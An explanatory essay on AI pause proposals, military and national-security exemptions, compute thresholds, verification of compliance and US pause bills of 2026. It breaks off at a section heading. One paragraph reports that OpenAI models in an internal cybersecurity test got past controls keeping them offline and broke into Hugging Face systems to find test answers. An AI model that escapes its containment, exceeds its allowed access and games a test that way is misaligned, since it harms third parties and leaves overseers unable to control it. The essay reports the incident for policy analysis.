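# Military exemptions from an AI pause, and whether leading on safety gives an advantage

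## What a pause, a security exemption and safety leadership mean

An AI pause is a temporary halt, by law, treaty or company decision, to training or releasing AI systems above some limit. Anyone drafting one soon has to consider whether the government's own defence and intelligence agencies would have to stop too. People who argue about pauses mostly have companies in mind, but whether these agencies are exempt affects whether another state would join the pause, obey it, or believe that anyone else was obeying it. The answer depends partly on whether the country or firm that goes first on safety gains an advantage or falls behind.

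### What can stop, and who can stop it

Companies build a large AI model in stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. Pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, gives the model its basic abilities by training it on a huge body of data. Further training follows, then testing, then release. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, postponed pretraining its next flagship by at least six weeks. Its smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

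A halt to release applies after a model has been trained. In June 2026 US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*). Access returned after several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The order restricted who could use the models but did not undo their training.

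Lawmakers could also stop the construction of data centres, the large buildings full of chips where AI models are trained. Senator Bernie Sanders and others proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. This would slow training in general without anyone having to define which models are too powerful.

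A single firm can start or end a pause whenever its managers decide to, but only that firm is delayed. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Firms could agree to stop together, though competition law complicates this. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said a joint slowdown must not feel like "collusion among the frontier labs". A state can require every firm on its territory to pause at once, and several states can do this together by treaty.

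AI companies and governments differ considerably in how much control they have over military work. Anthropic or OpenAI can refuse to sell to an army, but neither can stop the army from training a model with someone else. A government can bind its own agencies, but it needs a rival government's agreement to bind that rival's agencies.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so which models qualify changes. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but no longer is. A law needs a more stable, measurable criterion, and one common choice is a compute threshold, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, gave the reasoning in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which called total computation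 a good proxy for how powerful a model is. The House version of a pause bill from September 2026 sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that number. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. On that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The number of operations is a rough proxy for ability, because better training methods get more ability out of the same arithmetic, and drafters have tried other triggers. A US order of June 2026 uses a model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which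 officials measure with a classified benchmark (R&D World, 2026), so outsiders cannot rerun the test.

Software flaws also illustrate dual use, which means having both civilian and military uses. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Anthropic's Mythos, and the same model can write working attacks on the flaws it finds. A ministry that wanted to pause only military AI or only civilian AI could not do so by classifying each model as one or the other, because Mythos is both. The ministry would have to regulate who uses the model and for what.

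Classified work is work that a government keeps secret by law and shows only to people it has cleared. It conflicts with verification, in which one party checks that another keeps its commitments. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that monitoring AI may come to resemble monitoring nuclear programmes, because the largest systems need data centres that are hard to hide and can draw a gigawatt of power or more. He is probably right that the buildings are hard to hide, but a satellite photograph does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An army also has more reason than a company to keep inspectors out.

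### Three forms of security exemption

A security exemption is a provision that leaves military, intelligence or other national security work outside a rule. It can take three forms:

- An express clause names the work and takes it out of the rule. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
- A waiver is permission for one project to continue, which a named official gives case by case. When the US government paused funding in 2014 for certain experiments with influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, the head of a funding agency could let a project go on as urgently necessary for public health or national security.
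- An exemption by definition arises because the rule's definitions do not reach security work, though no clause takes it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers a system only if an operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before, so a model that an intelligence agency trained for its own analysts would fall outside.

The last example is an inference from the coverage tests that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. The sponsors may not have been thinking about intelligence agencies at all, so the gap may be unintended. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious security breach, and their definitions may well miss that breach too, because it began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

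The forms also differ in how easily a rival can see them. Anyone can read an express clause and complain about it. A waiver at least requires a named official to make a decision, although the decision may be secret. To find an exemption by definition, a foreign government would have to work through the definitions and notice what they leave out.

### What going first might bring

Safety leadership means adopting stricter safety rules or practices before rivals do, or writing the rules that others adopt. The leader gives up speed, money or capability to do this. People who claim that leading still gives an advantage can have quite different benefits in mind.

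One possible advantage of leading on safety is a military or technological lead. The argument for this is that careful developers end up with systems they can rely on, which an army should value more than most customers do. The opposing belief, which Nolan calls long held, is that a pause would give China an advantage. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute answered that six months was not long enough for other countries to catch up. That answer is weaker now because frontier models are released more often. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in the first part of 2026. Six months was about one release cycle in 2023 and is nearly four at the newer pace, so a six-month pause is now a bigger request. These figures leave out how much better each release is and how far behind competitors are, so they do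 not show whether China would take the lead.

Leading on safety can bring a firm commercial gain in two ways, which people often confuse. Customers may prefer a firm they trust. Amodei (2026) roughly hopes for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he describes a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. Or the firm may gain because safety rules hurt its smaller competitors more. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made that charge against Amodei's proposals, calling them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the big firms they are supposed to restrain. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups cannot. A rule could easily make customers safer and also make business harder for startups. Anthropic's shares were up more than 10 per cent on the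 day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the stock was recovering from a slide the week before, and one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors think.

The remaining gain is influence over rules. A firm or state that already follows a safety practice can offer it as a model for others. In one essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This influence does not depend on a technological lead. A government with no frontier developer can write rules that many countries copy, and a firm may profit from a reputation for safety without any benefit to its home country's military.

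### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, was the first call for a pause to get wide attention. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Under its terms, other AI research could continue, and so could the use of systems already on the market. More than 31,000 people signed the letter. It does not mention armed forces, so it is unclear whether a defence laboratory would have counted as a key actor.

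The leading labs carried on. Amodei has since written that slowing down made little sense at the time, because researchers could learn little about the risks of stronger models from the weak ones they had. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to stop together, dealt with the timing problem by tying the halt to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, and agreeing with the principle does not commit a lab to pausing. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.

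In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the breach a "warning shot" and lists delayed training runs among the consequences. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not see its significance.

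The model behind most of the activity was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pause on releases would not have covered it. Such a pause would also not cover a model that a defence ministry trains for its own network. A rule meant to prevent accidents of this kind has to apply to training and internal testing, which are also the parts of military work that governments are least willing to open to outsiders.

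A week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced the full text with 1,224 signatures, including Amodei's. The count later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but the letter did not call for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A rough count on thezvi's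 page, using headcounts from LinkedIn, suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, and that those who signed at Anthropic were relatively senior. The letter does not mention military work either.

Bills to impose a pause followed in September. None had become law by the end of November, but by then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Sanders intends to bring his pause bill back in January.

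### How the two questions connect

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Each player would rather everyone slowed down than everyone raced, but each does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" described countries as well as companies in these terms.

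A government that sees AI this way thinks that restraint would make it fall behind, and that this would be most dangerous in the armed forces. Willison notes that Amodei, for example, has warned of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. An official with that fear might accept a pause on companies, but would want classified programmes exempted under the widest wording that the legislature or the treaty partners would accept. An official who thought that caution did little harm to the country's position, or improved it, could accept a much narrower exemption, perhaps a few waivers for projects that somebody is prepared to take responsibility for.

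## How a military exemption changes what a pause does

### The case for an exemption

An official who wants to exempt classified programmes from a pause would probably argue first that no pause will happen without the exemption. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. The Internet Governance Project, in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), doubts that the US, China, Russia and others would trust one another enough to stop, or would let foreigners inspect their most advanced hardware and software. It concludes that no global pause can work. Someone who still wants a pause could treat the same obstacles as a reason to exempt the work that governments will not open to inspection.

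Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed something like this in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would certify each country's rules for civilian AI, meaning everything except what a state builds under its own authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. They thought that arms control for military AI was desirable but would come slowly, while civilian rules already suited states' interests and could be used to test methods that might later apply to armed forces. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a reason why civilian AI might be easier to govern: governments tend to treat one side's gain in military AI as the other's loss, and may not see civilian AI that way.

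This is persuasive for safety standards but much less so for a pause. If a country certifies the AI in its banks and hospitals but not in its army, the banks and hospitals are still safer. A pause is meant to stop everyone from training models above the limit, so it fails if the army trains one. Trager and his colleagues also expected serious risks to appear first in private companies, because those companies did most frontier development. A pause with a military exemption would undermine that assumption, because if companies have to stop and the defence ministry does not, the ministry may eventually have the most capable models.

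A government may also want an exemption as insurance. If a rival signs the pause but secretly keeps training, a country with a classified programme still running can respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises a similar worry, that democratic allies should not be held back by safeguards that others ignore, though its proposed remedy is to bring all the main AI states into one forum. There are enough chips in the world for someone to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

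The right to leave the agreement provides some of the same insurance as a military exemption. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes letting a signatory withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Clauses of this kind have a mixed record. The US used one in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke's clause is also designed for an outsider that starts building where others can see it, and it gives less protection against a signatory that cheats in secret, which could be well ahead by the time anyone gives notice. But a military exemption covers the rival as well, and if both sides keep a classified programme, each faces the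 threat it wanted the exemption to insure against.

The remaining argument is that defenders need current systems. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says that cyberattacks are so common that "no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools" in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker. It adds that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model to help them break into Taiwanese government websites. Anyone can download and run the files of such a model, and no treaty can recall them.

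This is a good argument for letting armies use AI, but it does not show that they must train new models. A halt to training leaves existing tools in place, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) expressly keeps current AI in service. Defenders would run into trouble later, once attackers outside the pause had better models. Scher and his colleagues guess that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the US and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else did. The need for up-to-date defences is therefore a serious objection to a US-only pause and a weaker one to a pause that includes China.

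### The case against

An exemption encourages leakage, in which restricted work moves to parts of the economy or state that the rule doesn't cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes how armies increasingly depend on the civilian sector for cloud computing, models and researchers. In April 2026, the Pentagon and Google agreed that the Pentagon could use Google's Gemini models in classified settings. Google reportedly also agreed to adjust the safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

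A pause that stopped Google and its competitors would cut off the Pentagon's supply of new models, even if the military were exempt. The Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025) warns that defence officials seem to assume, perhaps wrongly, that exemptions will protect them from civilian rules. To make the exemption useful, the government would have to let companies keep training models under military contracts. Without breaking any rules, the same engineers would then build the next model on the same chips for a different customer, and after the pause the company would still know what it had learned.

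Governments also stretch the term "national security" to cover welfare systems. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a Spanish system that decides who gets help with electricity bills. A civil society group asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. Serbia's government gave the same reason for denying its equality commissioner access to a welfare algorithm. Neither government moved work to escape a rule, so these cases show how officials use the term but are only indirect evidence about leakage.

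Courts may be too slow to enforce a narrow legal definition of the exemption, which its supporters could offer as a safeguard. Spain's Supreme Court rejected the government's excuse and ordered the release of the code in 2025, seven years after the request, whereas a company can train a frontier model in a few months. A limit on the number of exempt chips would be easier to enforce than a definition of military purposes, if the number is small enough.

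As an illustration, take an imaginary country with one million chips in the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Its government exempts 5 per cent of them, which is 50,000 chips. Suppose that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its peak rate, and that all of them work on one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

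That is about fifteen times a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which the chips would pass on the sixth day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to Scher and colleagues, so the exempt run would be nearly forty times as large. Even a five per cent exemption allows a run of this size, because the threshold applies to a single training run and a large country has far more chips than one run needs.

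The calculation generously assumes that nothing breaks down, but even at half the speed the run would reach nearly eight times the threshold. The choice of threshold matters more. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with fixed limits, two of which prohibit training only above 10^27 operations. The 50,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach that limit.

Critics also object that the riskiest work would continue with the least scrutiny. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* made this objection to President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which largely exempted security agencies. It called for the same baseline rules across government, with narrow, public modifications where an agency could justify them. Patel (2023) told senators in *AI Insight Forum* that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had found little public evidence that many of the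 security agencies' AI tools work. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) says the Pentagon is now deploying models without the rigorous testing that earlier administrations did.

These critics worry mostly about surveillance and hasty deployment, not the training of frontier models. But secrecy also makes training hard to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey because governments often do not publish their defence rules, and a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

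A defence ministry would answer that its secret work is still regulated. It has its own standards and tests, and good reason to avoid weapons that fail. That might satisfy the country's own legislators, if some of them have clearance to read the test results. It does little to reassure a foreign government, which has to take the standards on trust.

A foreign government might even read the exemption as bad faith. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices that would let outsiders check what a data centre's chips have been doing. It points out that checks at some data centres reveal nothing about the others, and that governments might keep racing in secret. States have reason to be suspicious, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty banning such weapons.

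The reply is that an exemption open to every party, in a text that every party has read, is not a deception. Governments already assume that their rivals have secret military projects, and nuclear safeguards have long had a similar provision, paragraph 14, which lets a state take submarine fuel out of ordinary inspection. This answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, but it is less help to an inspector who finds an undeclared building full of chips and has to decide what it means.

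### What an undeclared cluster would prove

As a second example, suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is cheating on a pause, and then find a large cluster of chips that it did not declare. Suppose also that every cheating state has such a cluster, as do 1 per cent of honest states, perhaps because of bad record-keeping. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would be cheating and all of them would have an undeclared cluster, as would nine of the 900 honest states. Inspectors would therefore find a cluster in 109 states, 100 of which are cheating, so finding one raises the chance that a state is cheating from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent.

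Suppose the pause has a military exemption and half of the 900 honest states keep an undeclared cluster for permitted work. Inspectors would then find clusters in 550 states, 450 of them honest and the same 100 cheating, so finding a cluster raises the chance that a state is cheating only to 18 per cent.

The inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The result depends on how much more often cheats have undeclared clusters than honest states do, which is 100 times as often in the first case and twice as often in the second. A government that was 92 per cent sure could ask its allies for sanctions. At 18 per cent it would struggle to persuade them, but it would be more worried than before the inspection and might well expand its own classified programme to be safe.

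Most of this damage comes from keeping the clusters' locations secret. If states had to declare the location and size of their exempt clusters, but not what ran on them, an undeclared cluster would again be rare among honest states and the figure would go back towards 92 per cent. Such declarations would not catch a state that did forbidden civilian work inside a declared military site.

### Six ways to treat military work

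The drafters of a pause have several options between exempting everything and exempting nothing. The table compares them, assuming the parties comply.

| Design | What it prevents | What inspectors would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | Training above the threshold by civilian developers | Check civilian sites and stay out of military ones |
| Compute quota | Military training beyond what the exempt chips can do | Count the chips at exempt sites and look for others |
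| Use allowed, training barred | New frontier models in either sector | Tell training from use on classified machines |
| Case-by-case waivers | Military projects that no official has approved | Compare the work at a site with the terms of its waiver |
| Cleared inspectors | Any training that the pause forbids, including secret work | Enter classified sites and report only whether the state complies |
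| No exemption | All training above the threshold | Enter any site and search for hidden ones |

Full exclusion is the easiest option to negotiate and check, but it leaves the most dangerous gap. A duty to declare the exempt sites would improve this option with little effort, but it would not restrict the models the army trains there.

A quota has to limit time as well as chips. On the figures in the first illustration, about 3,200 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, and about 800 would do it in a year. A quota low enough to keep the army under that threshold would be too low to check by satellite, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-class chips, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images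 found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket.

Allowing armed forces to use AI models but not train them answers most of the defenders' argument, and it looks like the best compromise if inspectors can check it. They would have to tell use from training when both happen on the same chips. Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by physical measurements. For AI chips, Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant features that would reveal whether a chip is training. Until these exist, they would give inspectors continuous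 physical access, which armed forces would resist. Armies would also want to train existing models further on their own secret data. Drafters would have to decide how much of this counts as use, or an army could gradually turn an old model into a much better one.

The main difficulty with waivers is deciding who grants them. A national official knows the project but works for the government that wants it. An international body would be more independent, but the state would have to tell it what the project is. Waivers suit a rare emergency better than a permanent programme, and they restrain very little if the official approves every request.

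An army could keep its AI work secret without being exempt from the pause. It would obey the same limits as everyone else, and a small group of inspectors with security clearance would check that it did. If the inspectors all come from the army's own country, they can reassure its legislature but probably not its rivals. Foreign inspectors would need methods that do not expose the models. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use, then confidentially check these records against the declared work. Both sides would have to vet the devices, and many of them do not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors checking chips do not also see unrelated military equipment, such as submarines. Agreeing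 on the inspections could take many years. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, had existed for thirteen years before states settled on its model inspection agreement.

A pause with no exemption has the strictest terms, and inspectors would have to be able to go anywhere. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists some of the places they would need to search, including secret rooms in declared data centres and facilities not declared as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a thorough search could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The exempt cluster in the first illustration, with 50,000 chips, falls within that range. If inspectors cannot find a site of that size, a strict pause could leave as much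 computing power in use as the 5 per cent exemption would, but only governments willing to cheat would have it.

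## The pause bills in Congress and whom they cover

Members of Congress have introduced four bills since 2025 that would stop, slow or screen work on advanced AI. Their sponsors talk mostly about companies, so whether a Pentagon or intelligence programme would have to stop depends on wording that they may not have thought about. It also depends on who does the training, because a rule that does not cover a government agency can still bind its contractors.

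| Bill | What it would do | An agency's own programme | A contractor's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause training above 10^25 operations | Probably free to continue, unless the full text names agencies | Would probably have to stop |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres | Could train in existing centres but probably not build more | Could train in existing centres but not build more |
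| AI Kill Switch Act | Let officials order a company to shut down or slow a model | Probably outside the bill | Inside only if the model earns enough |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require a federal evaluation before commercial deployment | Probably outside the bill | Probably inside if the contractor sells the model |

### What the superintelligence bill would stop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) comes from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust that threshold every year. According to The Standard, during the pause nobody could train or modify such a system, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised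 body of data), or deploy one that its developer had not yet released. An army subject to the pause could keep using the models it had, but it could not adapt them to its secret data.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, with no set end date. Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, opened about two months after President Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it took over existing agencies and their staff. The AI department would have to hire many of its experts away from AI companies, so a pause of a year or more seems likely.

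Afterwards, firms would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before "public deployment", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the approval requirement as covering any deployment. If only public deployment requires approval, an intelligence agency could run a model on its own classified network without it.

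The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Three US government laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Read literally, the ban would stop them from using any AI model that was good at that work. The sponsors were probably thinking of terrorists and careless companies rather than these laboratories.

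### Whether the Pentagon is a "person"

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. They also use "person or entity" for those who would face penalties for breaking the pause. The summary does not mention the armed forces, intelligence agencies or classified work, and neither do the accounts in Roll Call and The Standard. A one-page summary leaves out most of a bill, so the full text may still have a clause that settles whether they are covered. Without one, the wording probably does not cover the Pentagon.

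US courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. The Dictionary Act, which defines common words for all federal statutes, lists individuals, companies, firms and several kinds of association under "person", but not the government. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the presumption to a patent law that let "a person" ask for a review of someone else's patent. The Postal Service had asked for one, but the Court held, six to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" under that law and so had no right to ask.

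The presumption does not apply if a statute's wording or purpose clearly enough indicates otherwise. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents tapped the telephones of suspected liquor smugglers, although a statute provided that "no person" could intercept and divulge a call without the sender's permission. The Court held that this applied to federal agents too. It reasoned that a law against a general wrong can apply to the government, but a law that would take away one of the government's established powers normally does not.

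Someone who wanted the pause to bind the Pentagon could cite *Nardone* and argue that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an army trains it. The government would reply that equipping the armed forces is one of its most established powers. The government would probably win, partly because the bill's penalties don't fit an agency. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate. A general is neither a company decision-maker nor unaffiliated. Sanders and Casar write that entities would face the "corporate death penalty", which would be hard to impose on the Pentagon. This suggests that "entity" doesn't include government departments, though the word might seem wide enough to.

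The sponsors' stated purpose also suggests that the bill is aimed at AI companies rather than the military. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the two lawmakers list past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and present the bill as a way of holding the companies to them. The Standard reports that the House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate version to the Commerce Committee, and mentions no referral to an armed forces or intelligence committee. This is weak evidence, but a bill expected to shut down Pentagon programmes would normally interest those committees.

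Congress could remove the doubt with a short definition, such as the one in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "person" to include government agencies other than the one that ran the nuclear programme. Lawmakers can also name the Pentagon directly, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand did in a bill on the Defense Department's use of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill went to the Armed Services Committee. A statute that named the Pentagon would override NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum on military AI, wherever the two conflicted, though he might claim that parts of the statute intruded on his powers as commander-in-chief.

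If Congress keeps the summary's wording, a court may never rule on what it means, which would leave the Pentagon's own lawyers to decide whether the pause applied to the Pentagon. Anyone who sued would have to show that a secret programme existed and had harmed them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was monitoring them.

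A foreign government would also have trouble with this wording. A Chinese diplomat would reasonably read "no person or entity" as covering everybody, and might not know that American courts do not usually count the Pentagon as a "person."

### What happens to contractors

Companies are persons under the Dictionary Act, so a company training an above-threshold model for the Pentagon would probably have to stop. It might try to claim the government's immunity. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a case about a marketing firm that had sent recruiting text messages for the Navy, the Supreme Court held that contractors do not share the government's full immunity from lawsuits, although they have some protection when they follow valid government instructions. That case involved a claim for damages, so an executive facing 20 years in prison would be unwise to depend on it.

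This would greatly restrict the Pentagon, because it gets its frontier models from companies. Contractors also run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons. To use its exemption, the government would have to train frontier models with its own employees, which no agency has publicly done. If the pause lasted long enough, the government could hire engineers whom companies had taken off new models, which would be a form of leakage into the state.

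### The data centre moratorium

Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, in March. It mostly avoids the problem with "person", because it bans an activity without specifying who must refrain from it. Construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" once the bill becomes law. The bill has no security exemption. A court might still presume that such general words do not bind the government, but it would have less basis for doing so than under the superintelligence bill.

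The bill defines a data centre broadly. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if nobody uses it for AI. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons, but it draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so the government could keep it running but could not upgrade it.

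Existing centres could also go on training AI models, which limits what the moratorium would achieve. At about a kilowatt per chip, a 20-megawatt site holds around 20,000 chips of the H100 class. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier illustration, the time they need to reach the superintelligence bill's threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

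An agency or contractor that already had such a site could therefore train several models above 10^25 operations during the moratorium. The moratorium would limit how fast computing power grew, which would matter more after a year or two than in the first months.

The bill's reporting rules may be more demanding than its sponsor realised. The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, covering its energy use, water use and any agreements with government entities, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections to check the information. The bill makes no provision for a classified annex. If these rules applied to military sites, they would produce something close to a public list of data centre locations and sizes, and a cluster missing from that list would look suspicious. The Pentagon would argue that existing secrecy laws let it keep its sites off the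 list, and it might be right, since the bill does not repeal those laws.

The conditions for ending the moratorium are also poorly suited to a military data centre. Congress would first have to pass laws that require federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centres built afterwards could receive no government subsidy, and the communities around them could reject them. A centre on an air force base runs entirely on government money, and it is unclear whether that counts as a subsidy. This ambiguity suggests that the drafters had only private centres in mind.

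The bill deals with foreign competition through export controls. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips and related hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. These controls would start on the day the bill became law, when the United States would not have such laws either. Many allies would not meet the labour and environmental conditions, whatever they did about AI safety. But a government that wanted American chips would have some reason to pass similar laws, which a purely domestic moratorium would not give it.

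### Shutdown orders and rules for commercial models

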